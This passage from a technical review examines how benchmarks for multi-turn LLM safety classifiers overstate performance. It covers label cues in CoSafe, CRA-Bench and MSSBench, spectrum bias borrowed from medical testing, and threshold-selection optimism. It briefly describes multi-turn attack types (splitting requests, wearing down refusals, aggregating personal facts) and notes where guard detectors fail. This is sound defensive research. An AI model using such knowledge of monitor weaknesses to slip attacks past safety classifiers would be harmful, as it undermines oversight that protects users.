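The researchers' own simple score had an AUROC of 0.9999. It is a weighted sum of three signals: how far the topic drifts from the opening, how much information accumulates about named people and things, and whether refusals become rarer. A single-turn conversation has almost no room for drift, and the negatives' scores averaged 0.000.

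No conversation length occurs in both classes of CoSafe, so the researchers could not compare conversations of equal length within it. They therefore added 132 harmless conversations with three user turns from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. The AUROC of the weighted score fell from 0.9999 to 0.083. The drift signal responds to topic variety, and the ordinary chats varied more than the attacks, so the score ranked most of them as more dangerous than the attacks. In another check, the threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless ShareGPT conversations tested.

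### What remained in CRA-Bench

The researchers built CRA-Bench to remove the length cue. Its first version has 600 harmful conversations and 600 benign twins on matching topics, all with eight user turns, so the number of turns has an AUROC of 0.5. The number of words can still differ, and their trained detector, CRA-Net, takes the length of each reply as one of its eight inputs.

CRA-Bench has three kinds of attack. In fragmentation, the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. In conditioning, the user weakens the model's refusals by rewording and insisting. In aggregation, the user collects facts about a person that are harmless separately but harmful together.

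A program assembled the conversations from 75 handwritten templates, with separate templates for harmful and harmless conversations. A classifier can therefore label a conversation correctly by recognising its template. One user message appeared 200 times, and the researchers split the data by conversation, not by template, so training and test conversations could contain identical messages.

CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 on this version. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of every template, which gave 675 different strings, and repeated the training and testing. AUROC fell to 0.829. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity on development data, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%.

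The researchers plausibly attribute the loss to memorised templates, but a variant of CRA-Net without the penalty for encoding conversation length improved from 0.881 to 0.931 in the same comparison. Since all the conversations had the same number of turns, the penalty should have made little difference, so both changes may be partly due to variation between training runs. The paraphrased version doesn't test new wording either, because its training and test conversations draw on the same 675 strings. A later version with five kinds of attack has 2,000 conversations but still only 139 templates, each with eight paraphrases.

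The benign twins added another cue, because the harmful aggregation conversations are about invented people while their twins are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. On these conversations the weighted score had an AUROC of 0.159, so it usually ranked the harmless ones higher. The researchers attribute this to their name-finding program recognising more names in the twins, which inverted the signal for accumulated information. Their results suggest that drift mattered more. Removing the information signal lowered the AUROC further, to 0.000, but removing the drift signal raised it to 0.678. An AUROC of 0.000 means the score separated the classes perfectly but in the wrong direction, so a result far below 0.5 can be as clear a sign of a label cue as one close to 1.

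### A transfer test with two sources

The researchers also tested the detectors on conversations that did not come from their templates. The harmful class was the 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as written by people, and the harmless class was 222 ShareGPT conversations. Every conversation had three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on CRA-Bench, had an AUROC of 0.919. Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695, as mentioned earlier, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, compared with 0.992 on the synthetic test. The synthetic results therefore did not predict the large gap between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

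CRA-Net's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the harmful conversations came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. Any difference in subject, style or the model that wrote the replies could help to separate them. The weighted score shows how large such differences can be. Its AUROC on this test was 0.063, so reversing its sign would have given 0.937, better than CRA-Net. CRA-Net's inputs include the same three signals that make up the weighted score, so the difference between the collections could have helped it by accident, even though it had no chance to learn that difference in training.

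At the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with 1.8% false positives. The paper also lists a false-positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at 90% sensitivity, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

### Image size in MSSBench chat

Barrios and Barrios searched six image-and-text benchmarks for cues to the label and recorded the results on a Benchmark Card with seven fields. Two fields report how well a simple model can predict the label without the picture's content, one using the image file's properties and the other using only the request. A third lists any file property that determines the label, such as the source. The other four cover how much scores depend on the situation, the gap between ranking and labelling (the Spot-Stop decomposition), how prevalence affects a threshold set without labels,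 and whether the benchmark has a subset free of the measured cues.

The researchers found leakage through the image files in only one benchmark, MSSBench chat. A rule that calls a case unsafe if the longest side of its image exceeds 640 pixels labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. The safe pictures came from COCO, a standard photo collection, and the unsafe ones came from the web. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than the rule, at 88.4%. When the researchers chose the cutoff on a random half of the data, they got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 trials, and the average accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%, so the cutoff is not a result of tuning on the test cases.

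A model may not use a cue that the data contain, as the earlier check with resized images showed for two of the open models. For five of the commercial models, the researchers looked at the 212 cases that the size rule gets wrong, where a model that relied on size should be less accurate. They compared accuracy separately for safe and unsafe cases, because 80% of the 212 were unsafe and a model that flags nearly everything would have scored well overall. None of the five models was measurably less accurate in either class. Image size therefore probably didn't inflate these models' results, though their accuracy on the full benchmark could not have shown this.

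### Tests a developer can run

The easiest test is to train a classifier without giving it the text of the conversation. Its inputs might be the number of turns, the length of each side's messages, counts of question marks and polite phrases, and the model or template that produced the text. Barrios and Barrios did this with a logistic regression on seven properties of the image file, such as width, file size and compression quality, and obtained an AUROC of 0.879 on MSSBench chat. The developer should score each conversation with a version of the classifier that was not trained on it. Both members of a pair, and anything else made from the same scenario, should stay on the same side of each split.

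An AUROC near 0.5 means only that these features revealed no cue in a sample of this size. With 200 conversations in each class, a score unrelated to the label will have an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples, so a weak cue can go unnoticed. The developer may also have left out the feature that gives away the label. *UNMASK* (2026) offers a way to find more features. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that is either true or false for any text. A developer can then count how often each rule holds in the two classes. If there are many rules, some will differ between the classes by chance, so the developer needs to check the differences on conversations not used in the search.

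Another test removes the part of the conversation that decides the label. If twins first differ at the fifth turn, no classifier should be able to tell them apart using only the first four turns. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) ran a similar test on 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.6% were harmful. Given only the prompt, the best classifier had an average precision of 0.052, close to the 0.036 expected from random scores, so nearly all of its performance depended on the response. But the classifiers had trained on prompts and responses together, and the paper acknowledges that one trained on prompts alone might do better. A developer should therefore run the existing classifier on the shortened conversations and also train a new one on them.

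A high score on the shortened conversations may come from a cue in the opening that is unrelated to the harm, or the attacker may have already revealed the harmful purpose there. Somebody has to read the conversations to find out which. The test is harder to apply when harm builds up gradually, because no single turn is decisive. In that case, the developer can remove more and more turns from the end and see how early the classes become separable.

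A third test is to keep only the cases in which a suspected cue is equal in both classes, and score the classifier again on this matched subset. MSSBench embodied, a companion set with simulated scenes, has 380 pairs, but the two requests are identical in only 150 of them. On those 150, the average AUROC of the fourteen open models was 0.548, compared with 0.639 on the full set. Much of the above-chance performance on the full set evidently came from the wording of the requests rather than the scenes.

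Matching can discard most of a dataset. To correct MSSBench chat, Barrios and Barrios kept only pairs whose images had similar sizes and whose file properties did not clearly indicate which image was unsafe. This left 88 of 600 pairs. In this subset, the size rule was right in exactly 50% of cases and the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.427, but both results are products of the selection. When they retrained the regression within the subset, its AUROC was 0.597. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.383 to 0.686, but a test that swapped labels within pairs gave p = 0.043, so a weak cue probably remains. The safe and unsafe images still come from different sources, and a model might recognise the difference in photographic style.

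The correction changed how the models ranked. The fourteen open models' rankings on the subset and on the full set had a correlation of 0.71, and Qwen3.5-0.8B moved from thirteenth place to fifth. Some of this movement may be chance, since 88 pairs are too few to reliably detect small differences.

The last test is to train on conversations from some generators and test on conversations from another. A generator here can be a language model, a family of templates or a source collection. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* did this with the kinds of attack in CRA-Bench, each of which has its own templates. The table gives CRA-Net's AUROC for each kind of attack, with and without that kind in the training data:

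| Kind of attack | Original wording, included | Original wording, left out | Paraphrased, included | Paraphrased, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.959 | 0.447 | 0.417 | 0.161 |
| Conditioning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.914 |
| Aggregation | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.076 |

Only conditioning carried over, probably because a decline in refusals looks much the same in any template. When these three kinds of attack were left out of training and paraphrased, training on four other kinds instead of two raised their average AUROC from 0.38 to 0.59, but fragmentation and aggregation stayed below 0.5. Leaving out a kind of attack removes both its templates and its kind of harm from the training data, so either could explain these failures. To separate the two causes, a developer would need at least two generators for each kind of harm, and would leave out one generator at a time.

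The held-out generator must also supply both classes. Barrios and Barrios show the problem in a benchmark that merges two sources, MOSSBench and SIUO. All 167 SIUO items are unsafe, while MOSSBench has both safe and unsafe items. Thirteen of the fourteen models rated the unsafe SIUO items as safer, on the whole, than the unsafe MOSSBench items. A model's result on the merged set therefore depends partly on how it scores each source. In training data like SafeThinker's, every collection has a single label, so holding out one collection would give a test set with only one class, and AUROC would be undefined.

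Success on conversations from a new generator is stronger evidence than success on new conversations from the old one, but different language models can produce similar patterns. If they all write harmless users as polite and attackers as blunt, a classifier that relies on politeness will pass. The tests also give little evidence of how the classifier handles kinds of harm that none of the generators produced. Even a set without cues that give away the label could contain only attacks that are much more obvious, or much more alike, than those of real users.

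## How the choice of conversations changes AUROC, sensitivity and specificity

AUROC, sensitivity and specificity are averages over the conversations in a test set, so they depend on the mix of cases as well as on the classifier, even if the set has no label cues.

### Averages over kinds of case

Suppose some harmless conversations in a test set are easy, such as requests for recipes, and the others are sensitive, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. Suppose also that a classifier scores a random harmful conversation above a random easy one with probability 0.99, and above a random sensitive one with probability 0.70. If 90% of the harmless conversations are easy, AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961. If only half are easy, it is 0.845.

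The harmful conversations also come in different kinds. Let pᵢ be the share of harmful conversations that are of kind i, qⱼ the share of harmless conversations that are of kind j, and Aᵢⱼ the AUROC for those two kinds alone. Then

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

This follows from the definition of AUROC as a probability. If one harmful and one harmless conversation are drawn at random, they are of kinds i and j with probability pᵢqⱼ, and in that case the harmful one scores higher with probability Aᵢⱼ (ties counting half). For example, a classifier might have these values:

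| | Easy harmless | Sensitive harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Disguised attack | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With 80% open attacks and 90% easy harmless conversations, AUROC is 0.95. With equal shares of everything, it is 0.82.

The mix of harmless conversations can also change which of two classifiers has the higher AUROC. Suppose a second classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 against easy conversations and 0.85 against sensitive ones. Its overall AUROC is lower than that of the classifier in the first example when 10% of the harmless conversations are sensitive (0.940 versus 0.961), but higher when half are (0.900 versus 0.845). The two are equal when about 21% are sensitive.

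Specificity at a fixed threshold is a simpler average because it depends only on the harmless conversations. If a classifier leaves 98% of easy conversations and 60% of sensitive ones unflagged, its specificity is 94.2% when 90% of the harmless conversations are easy and 79% when half are. Average precision and F1 are not averages of this kind, because adding one kind of harmless conversation changes the precision for every kind of harmful one.

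Sensitivity is the same kind of average over the harmful conversations. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on short exchanges between young people and chatbots. One classifier, Aegis, missed 25% of the unsafe exchanges in a category covering self-harm, grooming and mental health, but 60% of those about privacy. The real chat logs contained 283 exchanges in the first category and 41 about privacy. The synthetic data contained 890 and 644, because the researchers had asked for the same number of scenarios for every detailed type of risk. If Aegis missed the same shares in both sources, and no exchange belonged to both categories, its sensitivity over the two categories would be 71% on the real exchanges and 60% on the synthetic ones. Covering the risks more evenly would therefore make Aegis look worse than it is on the mix of risks these users actually met.

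Yu and colleagues pooled real and synthetic exchanges in one test set. In their full collection, 88% of the unsafe exchanges are synthetic and 64% of the safe ones are real. In about 56% of the unsafe-safe pairs used to calculate AUROC on this collection, the unsafe exchange would therefore be synthetic and the safe one real, a comparison that never arises in use.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

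Medical researchers have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test may appear better than it is unless a study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. They thought better studies might have prevented the early optimism, and later disappointment, about two tests, one of them a blood marker for cancer.

The problem became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really does vary between groups of people. They attribute the variation to measurement error. A disease such as diabetes is defined by a cutoff on a continuous quantity, and a test that measures the quantity imperfectly makes most of its mistakes on people near the cutoff. In one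 of their simulations, where the quantity varied around a single average and 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. At the same prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% when most of the ill and the healthy formed two separate groups, which left fewer people near the cutoff.

Conversations also vary in how harmful they are, and a definition of harm has to draw a line. A language model told to write harmful and harmless conversations may produce few that are close to that line.

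In a case-control study, medical researchers recruit ill patients and healthy people separately. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that sensitivity is too high if the patients are more severely ill than those seen in practice. Specificity is too high if the healthy group is healthier than the people whom doctors would normally test, many of whom have other conditions that resemble the disease. A developer who tests a classifier on blatant attacks from one collection and everyday chats from another is using the same design. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that researchers often use case-control studies for the first tests of medical AI, and that these can inflate its measured performance.

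Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% in a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the study's figures, but 50% of the time based on those for the general population. Correcting the study's result for prevalence is therefore not enough, because sensitivity and specificity also differ between the two groups.

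Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured such effects across 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared studies by the diagnostic odds ratio,

(sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity)),

which is 81 for a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. According to Pavlou and colleagues, case-control studies in this analysis overestimated performance threefold. That sounds like more than it is. An odds ratio of 243 instead of 81 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 94% instead of 90%. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, estimated a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. Only five of its 487 studies had this design, though, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

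Individual meta-analyses give mixed results. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* found that a blood marker had an AUROC of 0.90 in studies whose controls included healthy people, and 0.85 in studies whose controls all had inflammation without infection. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* found the opposite, with a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93% in eight studies with healthy controls, and 95% and 96% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out the studies with separately chosen controls made no material difference. All these comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in their patients and equipment, so they cannot isolate the effect of the controls.

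### The same attacks against synthetic and real conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* offers a cleaner comparison because it changed the harmless conversations and kept the detector and the attacks the same. Its detector is based on GradSafe, which was designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with "Sure", the start of a compliant answer, and calculates the gradient, which describes how training on that pair would change the language model's weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts. To score a conversation, the researchers applied GradSafe to every sequence of up to three consecutive user turns and took the highest score.

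The harmful class was 537 attack conversations written by people. The researchers first compared them with the 183 harmless conversations by Gemini mentioned in the previous section, and then with 2,000 from WildChat, the public collection of real chats:

| | Synthetic harmless conversations | WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.984 (0.975–0.991) | 0.761 (0.738–0.784) |
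| False-positive rate at the synthetic threshold | 8.7% | 90.9% |
| Average precision | 0.995 | 0.428 |
| Best F1 | 0.974 | 0.526 |

The synthetic threshold is the one that gave the best F1 on the synthetic set. Its F1 and false-positive rate imply that it caught 525 of the 537 attacks, or 98%. Its sensitivity is the same in the second test because the attacks are the same. In that test it also flagged 1,817 of the 2,000 WildChat conversations, so only 22% of its flags were correct, compared with 21% if it had flagged every conversation.

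A developer can fix part of this failure by resetting the threshold, but with a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught only 40% of the attacks. Scoring each user turn separately worked better, with an AUROC of 0.810 and a sensitivity of 51% at the same false-positive rate. When the researchers scored all the user turns together as one text, AUROC again fell, from 0.978 to 0.738, and the false-positive rate at the synthetic threshold rose from 15.3% to 90.7%.

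AUROC also depended on the choice of attacks. The researchers divided the human-written attacks by type and compared each type with the whole WildChat sample. For the six types with more than a handful of examples, AUROC ranged from 0.724 to 0.873. The average of the six, weighted by the number of attacks, is 0.761, which matches the overall result, as the formula above requires. On 149 successful attacks generated by a program, AUROC was only 0.305. Testing all 686 attacks together would have given 0.662, which isn't representative of either group.

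### Other explanations for the fall

Replacing the synthetic conversations with WildChat changed several things, including the prevalence of attacks, which fell from 75% to 21%. F1 and average precision depend on prevalence, so they cannot be compared between the table's two columns, but AUROC and the false-positive rate can. With the synthetic test's error rates and the WildChat test's prevalence, F1 would have been about 0.85 instead of 0.974. Flagging every conversation gives an F1 of 0.854 on the synthetic set and 0.349 on the WildChat set.

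Prevalence also influenced the threshold. When three quarters of the cases are harmful, false positives have little effect on F1, so the best F1 tends to come from a low threshold. This helps explain why the threshold was so unsuitable for real traffic, but it doesn't explain the rise from 8.7% to 90.9%, because both rates come from the same threshold.

The length of the conversations also changed. Most of the synthetic ones had two user turns, while many attacks were longer. The detector takes the highest score in the conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to score high. Length therefore helped distinguish attacks from synthetic conversations, which probably inflated the AUROC of 0.984. The researchers removed this cue from the second test by sampling WildChat conversations with the same distribution of turns as the attacks. Some of the fall in AUROC may be due to this correction.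 To measure how much, the researchers would need to score synthetic conversations that match the attacks in length.

However, the number of turns cannot explain most of the false positives. The WildChat sample contained 740 conversations with two or three user turns and 1,260 longer ones, and the threshold flagged 1,817 in total. Even if it flagged every longer conversation, it must also have flagged at least 557 (75%) of the short ones, compared with 8.7% of synthetic conversations with a similar number of turns. The researchers matched conversations by number of turns, so real users' messages may still have been longer than Gemini's.

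Some of the WildChat conversations were also not harmless. The researchers checked the sample by hand and found jailbreak templates and other texts that looked like attacks, but kept them because real traffic contains them too. This is reasonable for estimating how often the detector would fire, but it means that a correct flag on a real attack counts as a false positive.

The averaging formula shows how common these cases would have to be to explain an AUROC of 0.761. If a share c of the sample scores like the attacks (AUROC 0.5) and the rest scores like the synthetic conversations (AUROC 0.984), the overall AUROC is 0.984(1 − c) + 0.5c, which equals 0.761 when c is about 46%. Even if every one of these cases scored higher than every attack, the share would have to be 23%. The false-positive rate of 90.9% is harder still to explain this way. The threshold flags 98% of attacks and 8.7% of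 synthetic conversations, so about 92% of the WildChat sample would have to be attacks.

Much of the difference must therefore come from what real harmless conversations contain. The researchers mention emotional and policy-sensitive discussions, technical instructions and role-play, none of which appeared in Gemini's chats about cooking and travel. The size of the drop may be specific to this detector. When the researchers built it on a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AUROC on the WildChat test was only 0.573. Qwen3Guard, by contrast, did equally well on synthetic and human-written conversations in the transfer test in the previous section.

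### When difficult twins make a classifier look worse

A contrast set can also make a classifier look worse than it would be in use, because its benign twins are designed to resemble harmful conversations and most harmless chatbot conversations do not. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the twins and 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and 2% of harmless traffic is as difficult as the twins. If all the benign conversations in the test set are twins, measured specificity is 80%. In use, specificity would be 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 99.5%. The test therefore gives a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 0.5%, which is about 40 times too high.

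ShieldGemma, for example, did far worse against XSTest's harmless prompts than against everyday instructions. A developer who saw only the XSTest result might have rejected a classifier that would rarely bother ordinary users.

Twins also affect the choice of threshold. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 for ordinary conversations, 1.5 for difficult twins and 3 for attacks. AUROC is 0.98 against ordinary conversations and 0.86 against twins. The developer wants a false-positive rate of 5% and can set the threshold on either kind of harmless conversation, or on a realistic mix with 2% twins:

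| Threshold set on | Sensitivity | Ordinary conversations flagged | Twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 91% | 5% | 44% |
| Difficult twins | 44% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 98% ordinary, 2% twins | 90% | 4.3% | 41% |

With the threshold set on twins, the classifier misses more than half of the attacks but flags almost no ordinary conversations. This is a poor trade-off if a 5% false-positive rate across all traffic is acceptable. It may be the right one if the operator most wants to serve people who write twin-like messages, such as nurses or security researchers. With the threshold in the last row, the classifier flags two in five of their conversations, which the overall false-positive rate doesn't show.

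### Which direction to expect

Kohn and colleagues' rule for medical tests also applies to safety classifiers. Sensitivity on the test set will be too high if its attacks are easier to recognise than real ones, for example because a language model stated the harmful purpose openly in each. It will be too low if the set overrepresents the kinds of attack that the classifier misses. This can happen when a developer includes as many examples of rare harms as of common ones, as in the example from *YouthSafe*, or collects attacks because they got past an earlier classifier.

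Measured specificity will be too high if the harmless conversations in the test set are blander than those in real use, as the synthetic ones were in the gradient study. It will be too low if difficult twins make up a larger share of the set than of real traffic. Their share of real traffic depends on the service. A set made only of twins about computer viruses would represent a general chatbot's traffic poorly, but could be quite representative for a tool sold to security companies.

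The errors in sensitivity and specificity can go in opposite directions. A set of blatant attacks and carefully matched harmless twins overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Its AUROC may be too high, too low or about right by coincidence. The diagnostic odds ratio has the same problem, because a rise in one measure can cancel a fall in the other.

Separate results for each kind of case are more useful than one average. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend that medical researchers describe how severe the disease was among their patients and report accuracy for subgroups. If a developer reports a specificity of 98% on easy conversations and 60% on sensitive ones, an operator whose harmless conversations are 80% easy and 20% sensitive can calculate an expected specificity of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 90.4%. This works only if the test set includes every kind of case the operator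 sees, with enough cases of each kind, and those cases resemble the operator's own. In the gradient study, the smallest of the six types of attack had 23 conversations, too few for a precise estimate.

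## What happens when the threshold is chosen on the data that is reported

Even if a test set has the right mix of conversations, its results can be too good if the developer used the same conversations to choose the threshold. By chance, some thresholds do better on a particular sample than they would on new cases, and a developer who looks for the best result tends to pick one of them.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

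*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the rules used in medicine, finds no single standard. The best-known rule is to maximise the Youden index,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect classifier and averages 0 for one that flags at random. If a set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the threshold with the largest J also has the highest accuracy.

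Developers can instead choose the threshold with the largest F1, or set a target for one of the error rates. With a target false-positive rate, they take the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the target. With a target sensitivity, they take the highest threshold that still catches enough harmful conversations. For the 400 conversations with five possible scores in the first section, the rules give these thresholds:

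| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest J | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Largest F1, 50% harmful | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Largest F1, 10% harmful | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| False-positive rate of at most 5% | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The F1 rule's threshold changes with prevalence, as in the gradient study, while the threshold with the largest J stays at 0.6.

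*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes three more rules. The first picks the point on the ROC curve closest to (0, 1), the corner where a perfect classifier would be. The second maximises sensitivity × specificity, and the third picks a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are both close to AUROC. These rules can select a different threshold from the one that maximises J. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at one threshold, and 98% sensitivity and 64% specificity at a lower one. J is larger at the lower threshold (0.62 versus 0.60), but the higher threshold is closer to the corner and has the larger product (0.640 versus 0.627).

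The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for a fast-growing disease and high specificity when the treatment is risky. The operator of a safety classifier might likewise want high sensitivity if a flag only sends the conversation to a more careful classifier, and high specificity if it closes the user's account.

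### Why the largest estimate is too large

Let J(c) be the true Youden index at threshold c, the value it would have on an unlimited supply of conversations from the same source. Let Ĵ(c) be its estimate from the development set. If the developer fixes c before seeing the development set, the estimate is unbiased, so E[Ĵ(c)] = J(c), where E denotes the average over all the development sets the developer might have drawn.

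Now let c* be the threshold that is truly best, and ĉ the one that looks best in the development set. Since the developer picked ĉ for its large estimate, Ĵ(ĉ) ≥ Ĵ(c*) in every development set, and averaging both sides gives E[Ĵ(ĉ)] ≥ J(c*). No threshold is truly better than c*, so J(c*) is also at least as large as J(ĉ). Together,

E[Ĵ(ĉ)] ≥ J(c*) ≥ E[J(ĉ)].

The gap on the left is over-reporting, which is how far the reported J exceeds, on average, the best J that any threshold could really achieve. The gap on the right is the J lost because the developer's chosen threshold is not quite the best. The two gaps add up to the optimism of the reported J, which is how far J should be expected to fall on new conversations from the same source.

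The argument holds for any measure whose estimate is unbiased at a fixed threshold, including accuracy and weighted sums of the two error rates. It holds only approximately for F1, which is a ratio and therefore slightly biased even at a fixed threshold. AUROC uses no threshold, so choosing one cannot inflate it, though other choices made on the same data can.

With only two thresholds to choose from, both gaps are usually small. Suppose the lower threshold catches an extra 14% of harmful conversations and flags an extra 10% of harmless ones, so its true J is 0.04 higher. With 100 conversations in each class, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.046, and the higher threshold will look better in about 19% of development sets. On average, the reported J would be about 0.005 above the better threshold's true J, and the chosen threshold's true J would be about 0.008 below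 it.

Most classifiers give fine-grained scores, which leave hundreds of possible thresholds. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, and that the best threshold has a sensitivity and specificity of 84%, so its J is 0.683. A large-sample approximation, which is rough in the first row, gives these averages:

| Conversations in each class | Reported J | J of the best threshold | True J of the chosen threshold |
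|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.683 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.683 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.680 |

In this approximation, over-reporting is three times as large as the loss from choosing a worse threshold. Both shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the size of the development set, so halving them takes about 2.8 times as much data.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, found almost the same over-reporting in simulations. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 people estimated them at about 90%, and studies of 200 people at about 86%. The shape of the score distributions had little effect on the bias at a given sample size. Linnet and Brandt had already written about the problem in 1986, and Ewald (2006), in *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic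 research*, had reached the same general conclusion.

### The depression questionnaire

Most of this work used invented score distributions, but *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used real people's scores. The questionnaire (PHQ-9) asks about nine symptoms and gives a total from 0 to 27. Doctors traditionally count 10 or more as positive.

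The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated the pool as the whole population. The cutoff with the largest J in this population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, as if each sample were a separate study. In each one they found the cutoff with the largest J and compared its apparent accuracy with the population's accuracy at 8. They also calculated each sample's accuracy at a fixed cutoff of 8. The table gives the average errors in percentage points:

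| Participants | Sensitivity, chosen cutoff | Specificity, chosen cutoff | Sensitivity, fixed cutoff | Specificity, fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The samples in both halves of the table came from the same population, so the choice of cutoff must have caused the difference. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the studies that used one diagnostic interview. Levis and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a questionnaire for depression after childbirth, which found that sensitivity was overstated by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

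The chosen cutoffs also varied widely. In samples of 100 they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% were 8. In samples of 1,000 they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% were 8. Specificity estimates from individual samples could therefore be too low or too high. They were 16 to 17 points below the population's value at 8 when the chosen cutoff was 5 or less, and 9 to 11 points above it when the cutoff was 11 or more. Even when the chosen cutoff was the right one, 8, the sensitivity estimate was too high on average, because a cutoff is more likely to be chosen in a sample where it happens to do well.

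These sample sizes are realistic, since the median size of the 100 original studies was 194 participants, including 28 with depression. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, 76% of which found a best cutoff different from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. The resampled studies produced such differences by chance alone, though many researchers attribute them to the characteristics of the people tested. A developer who finds a different best threshold for each language or category of harm should consider whether chance explains the differences before building the thresholds into a product.

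The study measures only over-reporting, because it compares every result with the best cutoff in the population. Adding the two errors at each sample size shows that J is overstated by 7.0, 4.6, 2.2 and 1.2 points. These are reasonably close to the 4.4, 2.4 and 1.5 points that the n^(−2/3) rule would predict after the initial 7.0. Cutoffs picked in small samples would also perform worse on new people than a cutoff of 8. If the three-to-one ratio holds here, including that loss brings the total optimism in samples of 100 to about 9 points rather than 7.

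### Why the rarer class takes most of the bias

A sample of 100 from this population contains about 10 people with depression and 90 without. Lowering the cutoff to catch one more person with depression raises measured sensitivity by 10 points, while each extra false positive lowers specificity by only 1.1 points. Sensitivity therefore varies much more by chance than specificity does, and choosing the cutoff with the largest J mostly selects for sensitivity that is high by chance. Levis and colleagues also point to the shapes of the score distributions. Scores were roughly normal among people with depression, but most people without it had low scores and a few had high ones.

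In large-sample theory, when the threshold is chosen to maximize J, the optimism divides between sensitivity and specificity in inverse proportion to the sizes of the two classes. At the threshold that maximizes the true J, harmful and harmless scores are equally dense, since otherwise a small move would improve J. A small shift from that threshold therefore moves it past equal shares of both classes on average. The random error in each share is larger when the class has fewer conversations.

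If 10% of conversations are harmful, about 90% of the optimism should be in sensitivity. In a balanced contrast set, it should be split about equally between sensitivity and specificity. With 540 attacks and 180 harmless conversations, three quarters should be in specificity. Specificity therefore needs more correction in such a set, though a developer who knows the medical results might check sensitivity and trust specificity.

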